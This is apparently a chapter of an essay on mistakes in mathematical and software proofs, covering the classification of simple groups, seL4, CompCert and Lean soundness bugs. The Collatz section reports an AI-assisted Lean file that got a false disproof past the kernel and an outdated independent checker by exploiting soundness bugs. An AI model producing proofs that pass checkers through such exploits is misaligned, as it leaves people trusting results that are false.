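If $G$ is simple and has even order, then $O(G)$ is trivial, so $G$ is unbalanced exactly when the centralizer of some involution has a nontrivial normal subgroup of odd order.

Suppose $t$ swaps object 1 with 2, and 3 with 4. Only four even rearrangements of five objects commute with $t$, so its centralizer has no odd part. With seven objects, the rearrangement that sends 5 to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 back to 5 also commutes with $t$, because it does not move the first four objects. Together with its inverse and the identity, it forms a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three elements, so the alternating group on seven objects is unbalanced.

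Normal subgroups of odd order in the centralizers of involutions make an unknown simple group harder to recognize, because they obscure the structure around them. The Unbalanced Group Theorem determines which simple groups have them. In every other simple group with an involution, $O(C_G(t))$ is trivial for every involution $t$, so the rest of the argument can proceed without this obstruction.

Walter's proof dealt with a particular family of groups. At a key step, it took for granted that a simple piece taken from the centralizer of an involution in one of these groups also belongs to the family. Arguments that pass repeatedly from larger groups to smaller ones often need a closure property like this, because otherwise the smaller group may not satisfy the assumptions of the next step.

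The agents' counterexample starts with a number system whose 49 elements are the expressions $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers modulo 7 and $i^2 = -1$. The group $PSL_2(49)$ consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with entries in this system and determinant 1, with a matrix and its negative counted as the same element. It belongs to Walter's family. Replacing $i$ with $-i$ in every entry is a symmetry of the group, and it is an involution because doing it twice changes nothing. The matrices without $i$ stay the same and form $PSL_2(7)$, a simple group with 168 elements, which is the piece that the operation picks out.

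But Walter had excluded $PSL_2(7)$ from the family. 虎嗅网 attributes the exclusion to 7 being a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of 2. An involution in $PSL_2(7)$ commutes with exactly 8 elements. Because 8 is a power of 2, the involution's centralizer has no odd part, which is unusual. An involution in $PSL_2(49)$, by comparison, commutes with 48. A reader would have had to test the closure claim with 7 to see it fail, and apparently no one had published the problem in forty years.

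The closure claim was a false lemma, so the route Axiom had chosen did not give a valid proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The second-generation books offered another route, but using it would have required a great many results that the agents had not formalized. Axiom instead consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had both worked on the original classification. They pointed the team to a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 about the largest pieces of a certain type that occur in centralizers of involutions.

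The agents used this theory to develop and formalize a new result, "Preservation of simple tops". Under suitable conditions, the relevant simple structure is preserved when passing from one subgroup to another. The result is Theorem 2.3 in the formalization's accompanying 35-page paper on the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Together with older results, it gives the version of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs.

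After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof that uses first-generation methods and doesn't rely on the new result. The old literature therefore already contained the materials for a correct proof. Cook, an applied mathematician not involved in the project, says that the theorem and the classification are correct but "the proof was flawed".

### Why the conclusion survived

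Aschbacher had long held that nobody can write an argument of this length and complexity without making mistakes. Group theorists nevertheless trusted the classification, and they were right, but they could have been wrong. If each of the 34 deviations had independently had a 1% chance of being irreparable, the chance that at least one was irreparable would have been almost 30%.

The structure of the proof makes its lemmas easier to repair than that calculation assumes. Classification arguments typically suppose that some simple group is missing from the list and consider the smallest such group. All the simple pieces of its proper subgroups are then on the list, so a large share of the lemmas concern groups that specialists know in great detail. When such a lemma fails, it fails at one of these familiar groups, and the repair is to treat that group as one more case. Both counterexamples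 above are familiar in this way, since $PSL_2(49)$ is on the list and $SL_2(5)$ is closely related to the alternating group on five objects. An overlooked case would make the theorem false only if it led to an unknown simple group.

The classification also now has at least three ways around Walter's mistake, and only one of them needed a new theorem. A proof that so many people worked on for so long tends to accumulate alternative arguments, although nobody collects them until a step fails.

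The search for new groups provided a different sort of evidence that the classification is complete. Between 1965 and 1980, mathematicians had strong incentives to find another sporadic group, and they found many. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted the Monster in 1973, seven years before Griess constructed it, so the methods of the time could detect even an enormous group before anyone had built it. The discoveries then stopped, which is reassuring but falls well short of proof. Constructing the Monster required a 196,884-dimensional algebra, and nobody would find a missing group of that size by accident.

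The quasithin groups are the strongest reason for caution. Specialists wrongly believed their proof of this part of the classification was complete, and for about twenty years their confidence that it contained no unknown groups rested on experience and an unfinished manuscript. They were right about the groups, but Aschbacher and Smith needed 1,221 pages to prove it.

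## The seL4 operating system kernel

The team that verified the seL4 operating system kernel had to write a specification before it could prove the kernel correct. The team found about as many errors in the specification as in the kernel itself.

An operating system kernel is the part of the system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) It allocates memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and keeps them from interfering with one another, so a bug in the kernel can undermine every program on the machine.

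Designers of microkernels try to limit the damage by moving as much code as possible out of privileged mode. In seL4, even the device drivers run as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, small enough for a complete proof. The team, based at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, also wanted a kernel that people would use. Heiser, one of the project's leaders, notes in his 2009 slides *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* that a commercial relative of seL4 was already running in more than 300 million devices.

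The team designed seL4 with the proof in mind. The verified version uses a single processor and keeps interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs. The programmers avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as `goto` and pointers to local variables. Klein and colleagues found that these restrictions tended to improve the design and slowed the kernel surprisingly little.

### Refinement

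The proof, written in Isabelle, connects three descriptions of the same kernel:

- The *abstract specification* describes what each operation does, without saying how.
- The *executable design* adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote it in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
- The *C code* is the kernel that people run. Programmers wrote it by hand, following the Haskell version, to make it fast.

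The scheduler, for example, decides which thread (a program, or a part of one) runs next. The abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick some runnable thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable design searches queues of threads from highest priority to lowest and picks the first runnable one. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

A lower level refines a higher one if everything it can do is something the higher level allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation $R$ that holds when a state $\sigma$ of the higher level and a state $s$ of the lower level describe the same situation. They then showed that every step of the lower level has a match above it:

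$$\text{if } R(\sigma, s) \text{ and } s \to s', \text{ there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

The two levels still agree after the step, so the argument applies again to the next one, and they can never drift apart.

Suppose threads A and B are runnable and C is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows a switch to A, B or the idle thread, so if the design picks B because it has the higher priority, the specification has a matching step. If C were still in a queue by mistake and the design picked it, the specification would have no matching step, and the proof could not be completed. The real design therefore checks that a thread is runnable before switching to it. A programmer could leave out the check to save time, but would then have to prove that the queues never contain a waiting thread.

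An invariant is a property that holds before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in proving that the executable design refines the abstract specification. A second proof showed that the C code refines the executable design, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can access, so the result covers malicious programs too. It also implies that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a call, if the proofs' assumptions hold.

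Refinement only limits what the kernel may do. A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification, though the computer would never do any useful work. The executable design rules out such a scheduler.

### Counting the defects

The seL4 project found 160 bugs in the kernel's C code, although its own pages are inconsistent about the total. According to the 2009 paper, student projects and work on a version for x86 processors uncovered 16 defects before verification had properly begun, and verification uncovered "another 144". *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also gives 160 in total. Heiser's slides list 16 bugs found during testing and, on a separate line, 160 found in C during verification, which suggests 176. But the slides also list about 150 bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification, and Heiser's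 overall total of 460 is correct only if the 160 C bugs include the 16 found during testing.

| Level | Bugs | How the team found them | Lines in Isabelle | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | about 150 | proof that the design refines it | 4,900 | 31 |
| Executable design | about 150 | the same proof | 13,000 | 12 |
| C code | 160 | 16 in testing and use, 144 in the proof about the C code | 15,000 | 11 |

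The line counts in the table are for the Isabelle versions, which put all three levels in the same notation. For the 8,700 lines of C that the programmers wrote, the rate is 18 bugs per thousand lines, of which testing and use had found fewer than two. This comparison is unfair to testing, because the team had spent only about two months testing and knew a proof would follow.

The figures for the design and the specification are rougher. Klein and colleagues report some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable design, and attribute about half of these changes to bugs. If bugs account for half the changes at each level, that makes about 150 for the specification and 100 for the design, but Heiser's slides give 150 for the design. Some mistakes may also be counted twice, since a forgotten check could require a change at both levels. None of these bug counts includes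 changes that only made the proof easier.

### What the bugs were like

One bug in the C code concerned interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention. On the ARM processors that seL4 ran on, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Most of the code handled this correctly, but in one place it compared the value with NULL, which is 0, so it would treat 0xFF as an active interrupt.

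Most of the 144 bugs found during the proof of the C code were typos, misreadings of the design, or places a programmer had forgotten to update when the design changed. None involved a flawed algorithm, because the C programmers were following a detailed design that had already been through its own proof.

Most of these errors would count as slips in mathematics. A misprinted decimal did not harm the Kepler proof, but a processor executes code as written. Klein and colleagues report that many of the simple errors were enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. Typing errors were also surprisingly common among the bugs in the executable design, even though the team had tested it fairly well.

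The proof about the design exposed the algorithmic bugs. The team had left out checks on values supplied by users, made assumptions that were too strong, or overlooked a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere. A missing check is similar to a missing hypothesis in a lemma. The operation works for every input its designer had in mind, but an attacker can supply others.

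### Errors in the description of correct behaviour

The error counts for the design and the specification are more relevant to human reasoning in general than the count for the code, since people already expect programs to have bugs. The abstract specification was the experts' statement of what they wanted from a small system they had designed themselves. They spent about four person-months on it and made about as many mistakes as the C programmers did, in a text a third as long as the code.

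A later change shows how such mistakes arise. After finishing the first proof for an early version of the kernel, the team added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but the kernel now had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, where the team had never needed to prove this safe. Some of the conditions they tried to prove were false. They had to treat special cases separately or change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, which took about a person-year.

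The specification may contain errors beyond the 150 that the proof exposed. A refinement proof compares two descriptions, and when they disagree, people decide which one to correct. If both contain the same mistake, the proof can still succeed unless the mistake breaks an invariant. Klein and colleagues anticipate the cynic's objection that a proof shows only that the program "has precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They agree, but answer that the specification is much shorter than the code and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to check.

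That is a reasonable answer, though the bug counts weaken it a little. The specification was shorter from the start, and the team still needed a proof to find many of its errors. Anyone can read the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and see that it is the right one, but it is harder to do the same for 4,900 lines about memory, messages and permissions. The seL4 project therefore still tests verified code to confirm that the specification describes what the developers intended.

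### What the proof assumes

The title of Heiser's slides promises "0 Bugs", with an asterisk that leads to the words "conditions apply". In 2009 the trusted base had five main parts besides Isabelle itself:

- the compiler and linker, which turn C into machine code
- the 600 lines of assembly code, which do things like save a program's registers when the kernel takes over
- the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel up
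- the management of caches, including the one that stores address translations
- the hardware.

The proof covered about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the start-up code. Isabelle's model treats the kernel's memory as one flat, consistent space, although the processor translates every address. The proof relied on an informal argument that this is safe because the kernel always uses the same fixed translation. The model did not require a proof of this, and the team proved only some supporting properties.

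*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a proof that seL4's machine code behaves as its C code specifies, so the team no longer had to trust the compiler or the linker. The proof compares the compiler's output with the source for this one program, so it does not require the compiler to be correct in general. Automatic solvers outside Isabelle do part of the proof, so the result is not strictly a single Isabelle theorem.

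The 2014 article also extends the proof from the specification to goals that users care about directly. For example, it proves that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change, and that a suitably configured kernel stops information leaking between programs. These results reduce the concern about errors in the specification, because the proof would have failed if the specification had allowed unauthorized changes. The work still assumes that the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are correct.

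The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect (a place where the code departs from its specification) in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Developers have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, including the multicore version and the one that supports virtual machines on Intel processors. They have also found small defects in every kind of unverified code within the verified versions, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

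If the proof is correct, the verified code has no functional correctness defects, so the record of zero defects is mainly evidence against problems that could have invalidated the proof, such as a soundness bug in Isabelle or a wrong model of C. It is weaker evidence that the specification is right, because the project does not count a behavior as a functional correctness defect if it follows the specification, even if the designers did not want it.

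### The cost

Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues attribute about 20 of these to the proof, 11 for seL4 itself and 9 for reusable tools and libraries. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line of C. They estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years the second time, including 6 for the proof. That total is twice the standard estimate for building such a kernel with no assurance.

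Heiser estimates that verifying seL4 cost \$6 million. The 2009 paper puts the cost of certifying software to a high conventional standard at about \$10,000 a line, or \$87 million for seL4, but *Proof Statistics* puts it at \$1,000 a line, or \$8.7 million. One of these figures is presumably a mistake. Depending on which is right, the verification cost, by his estimate, either about a fourteenth of the conventional price or about two-thirds of it.

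### 123 libraries in a few weeks

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

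The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than four billion inputs of just four bytes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 existing fuzz tests into theorems that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs come to about 180 million lines.

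Some of these theorems were false at first because the programs had bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies only to the patched version.

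The theorems are much weaker than the one about seL4. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, and a fuzz test may call only some of a library's functions. The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, a program that contains all the code it needs, and a RISC-V processor and Linux system that behave as modelled. But "does not crash" is far easier to state correctly than 4,900 lines of intended behaviour, and because the proofs concern compiled code, they do not rely on the compiler being correct.

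Claude also proved some results about correct output, which needed fuller specifications. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library conforms to the published standard for its format. This is a stronger statement than the round-trip theorem about zlib in Lean.

In another result, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard implementation, behaves. As a test, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the verified interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed on roughly 850 programs. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases.

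## The CompCert compiler

The 2009 proof about seL4 covers C code, which a compiler must translate into instructions the processor can run. Most compilers also rearrange the program to make it faster. A miscompilation occurs when the compiler silently turns a correct program into one that behaves differently. A proof about the C code then no longer applies to the program that runs.

Compilers can mistranslate even very simple code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of the widely used free compiler GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it into code that returned "true".

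Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, led the development of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. The first public version appeared in 2008. Leroy's team wrote the proof and most of the compiler in Coq (now Rocq).

### The theorem

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states the theorem in terms of a program's behaviour. This means its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Suppose CompCert turns a source program $S$ into compiled code $C$. Then for every behaviour $B$ that does not go wrong,

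$$S \Downarrow B \implies C \Downarrow B,$$

where $\Downarrow$ means "runs with behaviour". If the source program prints 5 and stops, so does the compiled one.

The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong, and it allows CompCert to reject a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so people still have to test whether CompCert compiles the programs they need.

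### Proved and unproved stages

In 2009 CompCert translated programs in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, most only slightly different from the one before. For each pass, the team proved that the translated program can match every step of the original with the same inputs and outputs. These proofs combine into one theorem about all 14 passes.

One pass decides where to keep the program's variables. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so variables have to share them, but two variables cannot share a register while both values are still needed. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, and Leroy left it to an unproved program. A short, proved checker then examines the arrangement and stops the compilation if two conflicting variables share a register. A bug in the unproved program can therefore make CompCert fail or produce slow code, but not wrong code. Proof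 assistants divide the work between tactics and the kernel in the same way.

Leroy found many of the passes that do no optimization "surprisingly tricky" to prove, although compiler specialists often regard such passes as obviously correct. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 76% are proof, 14% define the compiler, and the rest define the languages.

The proof began after CompCert had read the C file and ended before it wrote out the assembly code, a text version of the processor's instructions. CompCert's project page records how the proved part later grew:

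| Stage | In 2009 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text of the C file (parsing) | not proved | proved parser since 2014, with an unproved helper |
| Working out types and simplifying (elaboration) | not proved | proved type checker since 2015, the rest still unproved |
| Passes from simplified C to a list of instructions | proved | more optimizations and more of C, also proved |
| Printing the instructions as assembly text | not proved | still unproved |
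| Assembling and linking into an executable file | not proved | tools still unproved, but since 2016 the theorem allows for programs compiled in several files |

### The Csmith study

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, wrote Csmith, a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs. Each program prints a checksum of its variables at the end. The team compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler had probably made an error.

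Comparing checksums works only if every test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and 52 points at which a compiler may choose between several meanings. A test program that ran into one of these could produce different checksums even if every compiler was correct. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it, discards unsafe pieces, and adds checks for problems such as overflow.

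In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers. GCC had 79 and LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler, had 202. Of these, 95 produced wrong code and the rest made the compiler crash. The counts can't be used to rank the compilers, because the team tested GCC and LLVM far more than the rest and usually stopped after finding a few bugs in each commercial product. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

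At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, where a compiler does most of its optimizing. The most common cause was a faulty safety check. For example, a compiler can shorten "$x = c_1$ or $x < c_2$" to "$x < c_2$" if $c_1 < c_2$. One version of LLVM did this to "$x = 0$ or $x < -3$" because it compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, where −3 becomes 4,294,967,293, so 0 appeared smaller. When $x$ is 0, the original condition is true and the shortened one is false. To add this optimization to CompCert's proved part, a programmer would have to prove that both conditions always agree. An unsigned comparison does not establish the signed inequality $c_1 < c_2$ that the proof needs.

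Yang and colleagues also used Csmith to find six miscompilation bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, the part that reads and simplifies the C code. Because of one of these bugs, version 1.6 for PowerPC processors compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although `1 && x` is always 0 or 1. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's automatic conversions between number types.

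Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that instruction can only hold numbers up to about 32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule the instruction out. The assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. The team also found a handful of ways to crash CompCert.

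By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error, even after about six CPU-years of testing.

### How strong the comparison is

The people who formalized the Kepler proof and verified seL4 counted the errors they found. Their counts show that the original work contained errors, but not how many would have turned up in similar work with no proof. The Csmith study comes closer to making that comparison, because outsiders ran the same kind of test on compilers with and without a proof. They found middle-end errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. Only part of CompCert was proved, and the six miscompilations they found in it were all in an unproved part.

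This was still not a controlled experiment, because the compilers differed in more than their proofs. CompCert, for example, is far smaller. The study's measurements of test coverage imply about 330,000 lines of code for GCC and 440,000 for LLVM's C compiler, while the compiler part of CompCert's 2009 Coq code was about 5,900 lines. At the rate of wrong-code bugs per line that Csmith found in GCC, CompCert's proved part would have had about half a bug, and at LLVM's rate about one, so its size alone could explain why Csmith found none there. The estimate is rough, since a line of Coq usually does more than a line of C, CompCert had grown by 2011, and the team did not test all the compilers equally hard.

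CompCert also attempted fewer optimizations than GCC, which left fewer places for mistakes. Leroy described its methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s, and in his small set of benchmarks its code ran 12% slower than code GCC compiled at its second optimization level.

A small, simple compiler can still be unreliable. Yang and colleagues reported that TCC, a small compiler that hardly optimizes, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM. CompCert's front end had six miscompilation bugs, though they were so similar that they may reflect a single misunderstanding. The best reason to credit the proof for CompCert's reliability is that it forces programmers to justify the safety checks that most often failed in other compilers. The test results are consistent with this explanation but could not establish it on their own.

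Random testing also leaves some language features untested. In 2011 Csmith could not generate strings, floating-point numbers, recursion, function pointers, unions (which store different kinds of data in the same place) or programs that request memory while running. According to *Releases*, the release notes of AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, the developers fixed an error in 2018 that produced wrong code for some unions that contained bit fields (data packed into a few bits). CompCert handled bit fields outside its proved part until 2021.

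Researchers extending the proof to programs split across files found another error. One such program printed 2 instead of 0 when compiled with version 2.4. The program changed a variable through a pointer defined in another file, and CompCert's analysis of read-only data did not allow for this. The error did not contradict the theorem, which at the time covered only programs compiled as a single unit. Csmith's random tests did not cover this case either, because they were self-contained programs.

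A member of the Csmith team later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0, and another million through version 2.1 with an added optimization called inlining. Neither run exposed a miscompilation in CompCert. GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well with their optimizers switched off, and their only error was one by GCC in the first million. By then CompCert's advantage on these tests was that it made no detectable mistakes even when optimizing.

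### Errors in the trusted base

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined each part of CompCert's trusted base in the official compiler and two research versions. Besides the unproved stages in the table, this base includes the formal descriptions of C and of each processor, Coq itself, and the tools that turn CompCert's Coq code into an executable program. All the problems they found were outside the proved parts.

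Two of the bugs were in elaboration. In one, a program declared a four-byte array `t` and, on the same line, a second array the size of `t`. CompCert used the size of a different `t`, declared earlier in the file, and made the second array three bytes long.

Most of the bugs were in the code that expands and prints instructions at the end of compilation. CompCert printed the arguments in the wrong order for some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third. A research version printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. These bugs went unnoticed because compilers rarely use these instructions and nobody had tested each one systematically.

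Copying a block of memory caused a more serious problem. CompCert treats a copy as one instruction until the last stage of compilation, when unproved code expands it into real instructions. On four types of processor, this code incorrectly checked whether two of the registers were the same. CompCert therefore produced wrong code, with no warning from the compiler, the assembler or the linker.

Other errors were in the formal descriptions of processors. Some instructions overwrite registers as a side effect, and the descriptions of several processors omitted some of these registers. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in them. But as Monniaux and Boulmé point out, a programmer could have added an optimization that relied on them, proved it correct, and still produced a compiler that generated wrong code. AbsInt reported two similar errors in 2019, in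 the descriptions of PowerPC and x86 processors. The generated code was right, but the team had proved it correct "against the wrong specification".

The description of C is also a risk. Heiser gave this as a reason for not using CompCert to complete the seL4 proof, since CompCert's assumptions about C might differ from those in Isabelle.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by converting the Coq code into a working program, although researchers have worked hard to make that step safer. They think testing the processor descriptions against real processors would do more for CompCert's reliability. Their finding that the proved parts were free of bugs depends on knowing where each error was, and the release notes do not always include this. For instance, AbsInt lists wrong code generated for global variables of $2^{31}$ bytes or more, but does not identify which part of the compiler was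 at fault.

### Recent changes

The unproved front end continues to produce errors. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* reports that the February 2026 release corrects how elaboration converts values in `switch` statements, as well as minor errors in compile-time calculations. In March 2026 CompCert passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. CompCert's project page says this was the first time the developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler towards certification.

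Framatome, a nuclear engineering company, uses CompCert to compile software for reactor protection systems. This software contains long, repetitive stretches of code that copy signals from one place in memory to another. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes an attempt to speed up the software. CompCert compiled the copies poorly because its optimizations do not apply to the single copy instruction, and the code that expands this instruction was unproved and therefore risky to change.

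Berard and his colleagues moved most of the expansion into the proved part of a research version of CompCert. A proved pass now breaks each copy into pieces that the processor can handle directly, and only a simple translation of each piece remains unproved. The proof now covers the kind of case-by-case work in which the earlier memory-copy bug occurred. On real control hardware, the functions that distribute input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet put the new version into its product, and Berard and Kreckel do not expect it to replace any of the testing required for a reactor protection system.

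## Errors that remain after a machine-checked proof

The CompCert bugs that researchers could trace lay outside its proofs, in unproved stages or in wrong descriptions of processors. A machine-checked proof rules out mistakes in the steps of an argument, but its conclusion is true of the world only if four conditions hold:

1. The logic is consistent, so that nobody can derive a contradiction from its axioms and rules.
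2. The checker is sound, so that it accepts only proofs that follow those rules.
3. The formal statement means what its readers take it to mean.
4. If the theorem is about a program or a machine, the formal model matches the real thing.

A theorem of pure mathematics needs only the first three. Checking the proof doesn't establish any of them.

### The logic

In an inconsistent logic every statement has a proof, so having a proof does not show that a statement is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians therefore compare systems with one another.

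*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) begins its assessment of Lean's reliability by comparing Lean's foundations with set theory. Most mathematicians think of their subject as resting on set theory, but Lean uses type theory, which gives every expression a type, such as "natural number", and disallows expressions that combine types wrongly. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903 to exclude contradictions like the one he had found in "the set of all sets that are not members of themselves".

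To reassure mathematicians, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, and logicians have worked with inaccessible cardinals for most of a century without finding a contradiction.

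This leaves open whether the program applies the logic correctly. Hales wrote a post for Terence Tao's blog in October 2026, after people had found one fault after another in Lean's kernel. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) quotes the post's phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" but credits it to Tao, who only hosted the post.

### Soundness bugs in Isabelle and Rocq

Other proof assistants besides Lean have had soundness bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that people have found them in many systems, including his own, Isabelle, and that another could turn up at any time. He lists Isabelle cases from 2005, 2015 and 2025.

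In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted some circular definitions. They introduced a truth value $c$ and a type $T$ whose members are "true" and $c$. They defined $c$ as the claim that $T$ has at least two different members. If $c$ is true, the only member of $T$ is "true", so $c$ is false. If $c$ is false, $T$ has two members, so $c$ is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it did not follow a circle that passed through a type. Kunčar and Popescu proposed a stricter check and proved that it keeps definitions consistent. A user would be unlikely to write such a definition by accident.

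The Rocq team keeps a public list of critical bugs, with the affected versions and an estimate of how likely users are to run into each one. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues put the average at one critical bug a year. They attributed the bugs to the program rather than the theory, since an efficient type checker is complicated and its code relies on unwritten assumptions that later changes can break.

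These rates are a poor guide to how many false theorems people have accepted. A soundness bug makes it possible to prove something false, but that doesn't mean anyone has done so, and most of these bugs require a construction that ordinary proofs don't contain.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

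On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with help from AI, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But the file provided no evidence about the conjecture. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the file exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows.

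The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition uses "tree" inside another type, "list of trees", and Lean's kernel handles such nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type. Some types also have parameters that their members never use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped these parameters before checking them, so a meaningless expression there could go unchecked.

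Nanoda did examine it, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component of a record, such as the first coordinate of a pair, nanoda did not check that the expression named the right type of record. The Collatz file put such an expression in exactly the place that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug shortly before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

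On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team had a fix within an hour and released corrected versions.

De Moura names no accepted theorem that depended on the bug, and there are good reasons to think none did. Users normally write definitions through Lean's front end, which checks the neglected parameters and rejects the bad expression. Someone would have to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel to reach the bug. Also, by October a different kernel, whose algorithm the Lean team had proved consistent, had checked all of Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count.

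The Collatz bug was one of several. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in security and found more. The notes for Lean's 10 August release describe five of the fixed faults as soundness problems and one more as a possible soundness problem (Lean, 2026).

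Three of the five bugs could not be used to get a false proof past Comparator, the tool the Lean team recommends for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. The other two could, unless the user also ran an independent checker. For one of these two, the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) advised such users to update nanoda as well.

### Small kernels and independent checkers

Paulson blames the Collatz bug on the choice to build inductive types into Lean's kernel. Isabelle's and HOL Light's kernels contain only a few basic principles, so their developers had to construct inductive types and recursive functions from these, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. In return, a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. He notes that a number of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from kernel features, namely pattern matching and recursive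 functions. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, another small system of the same family.

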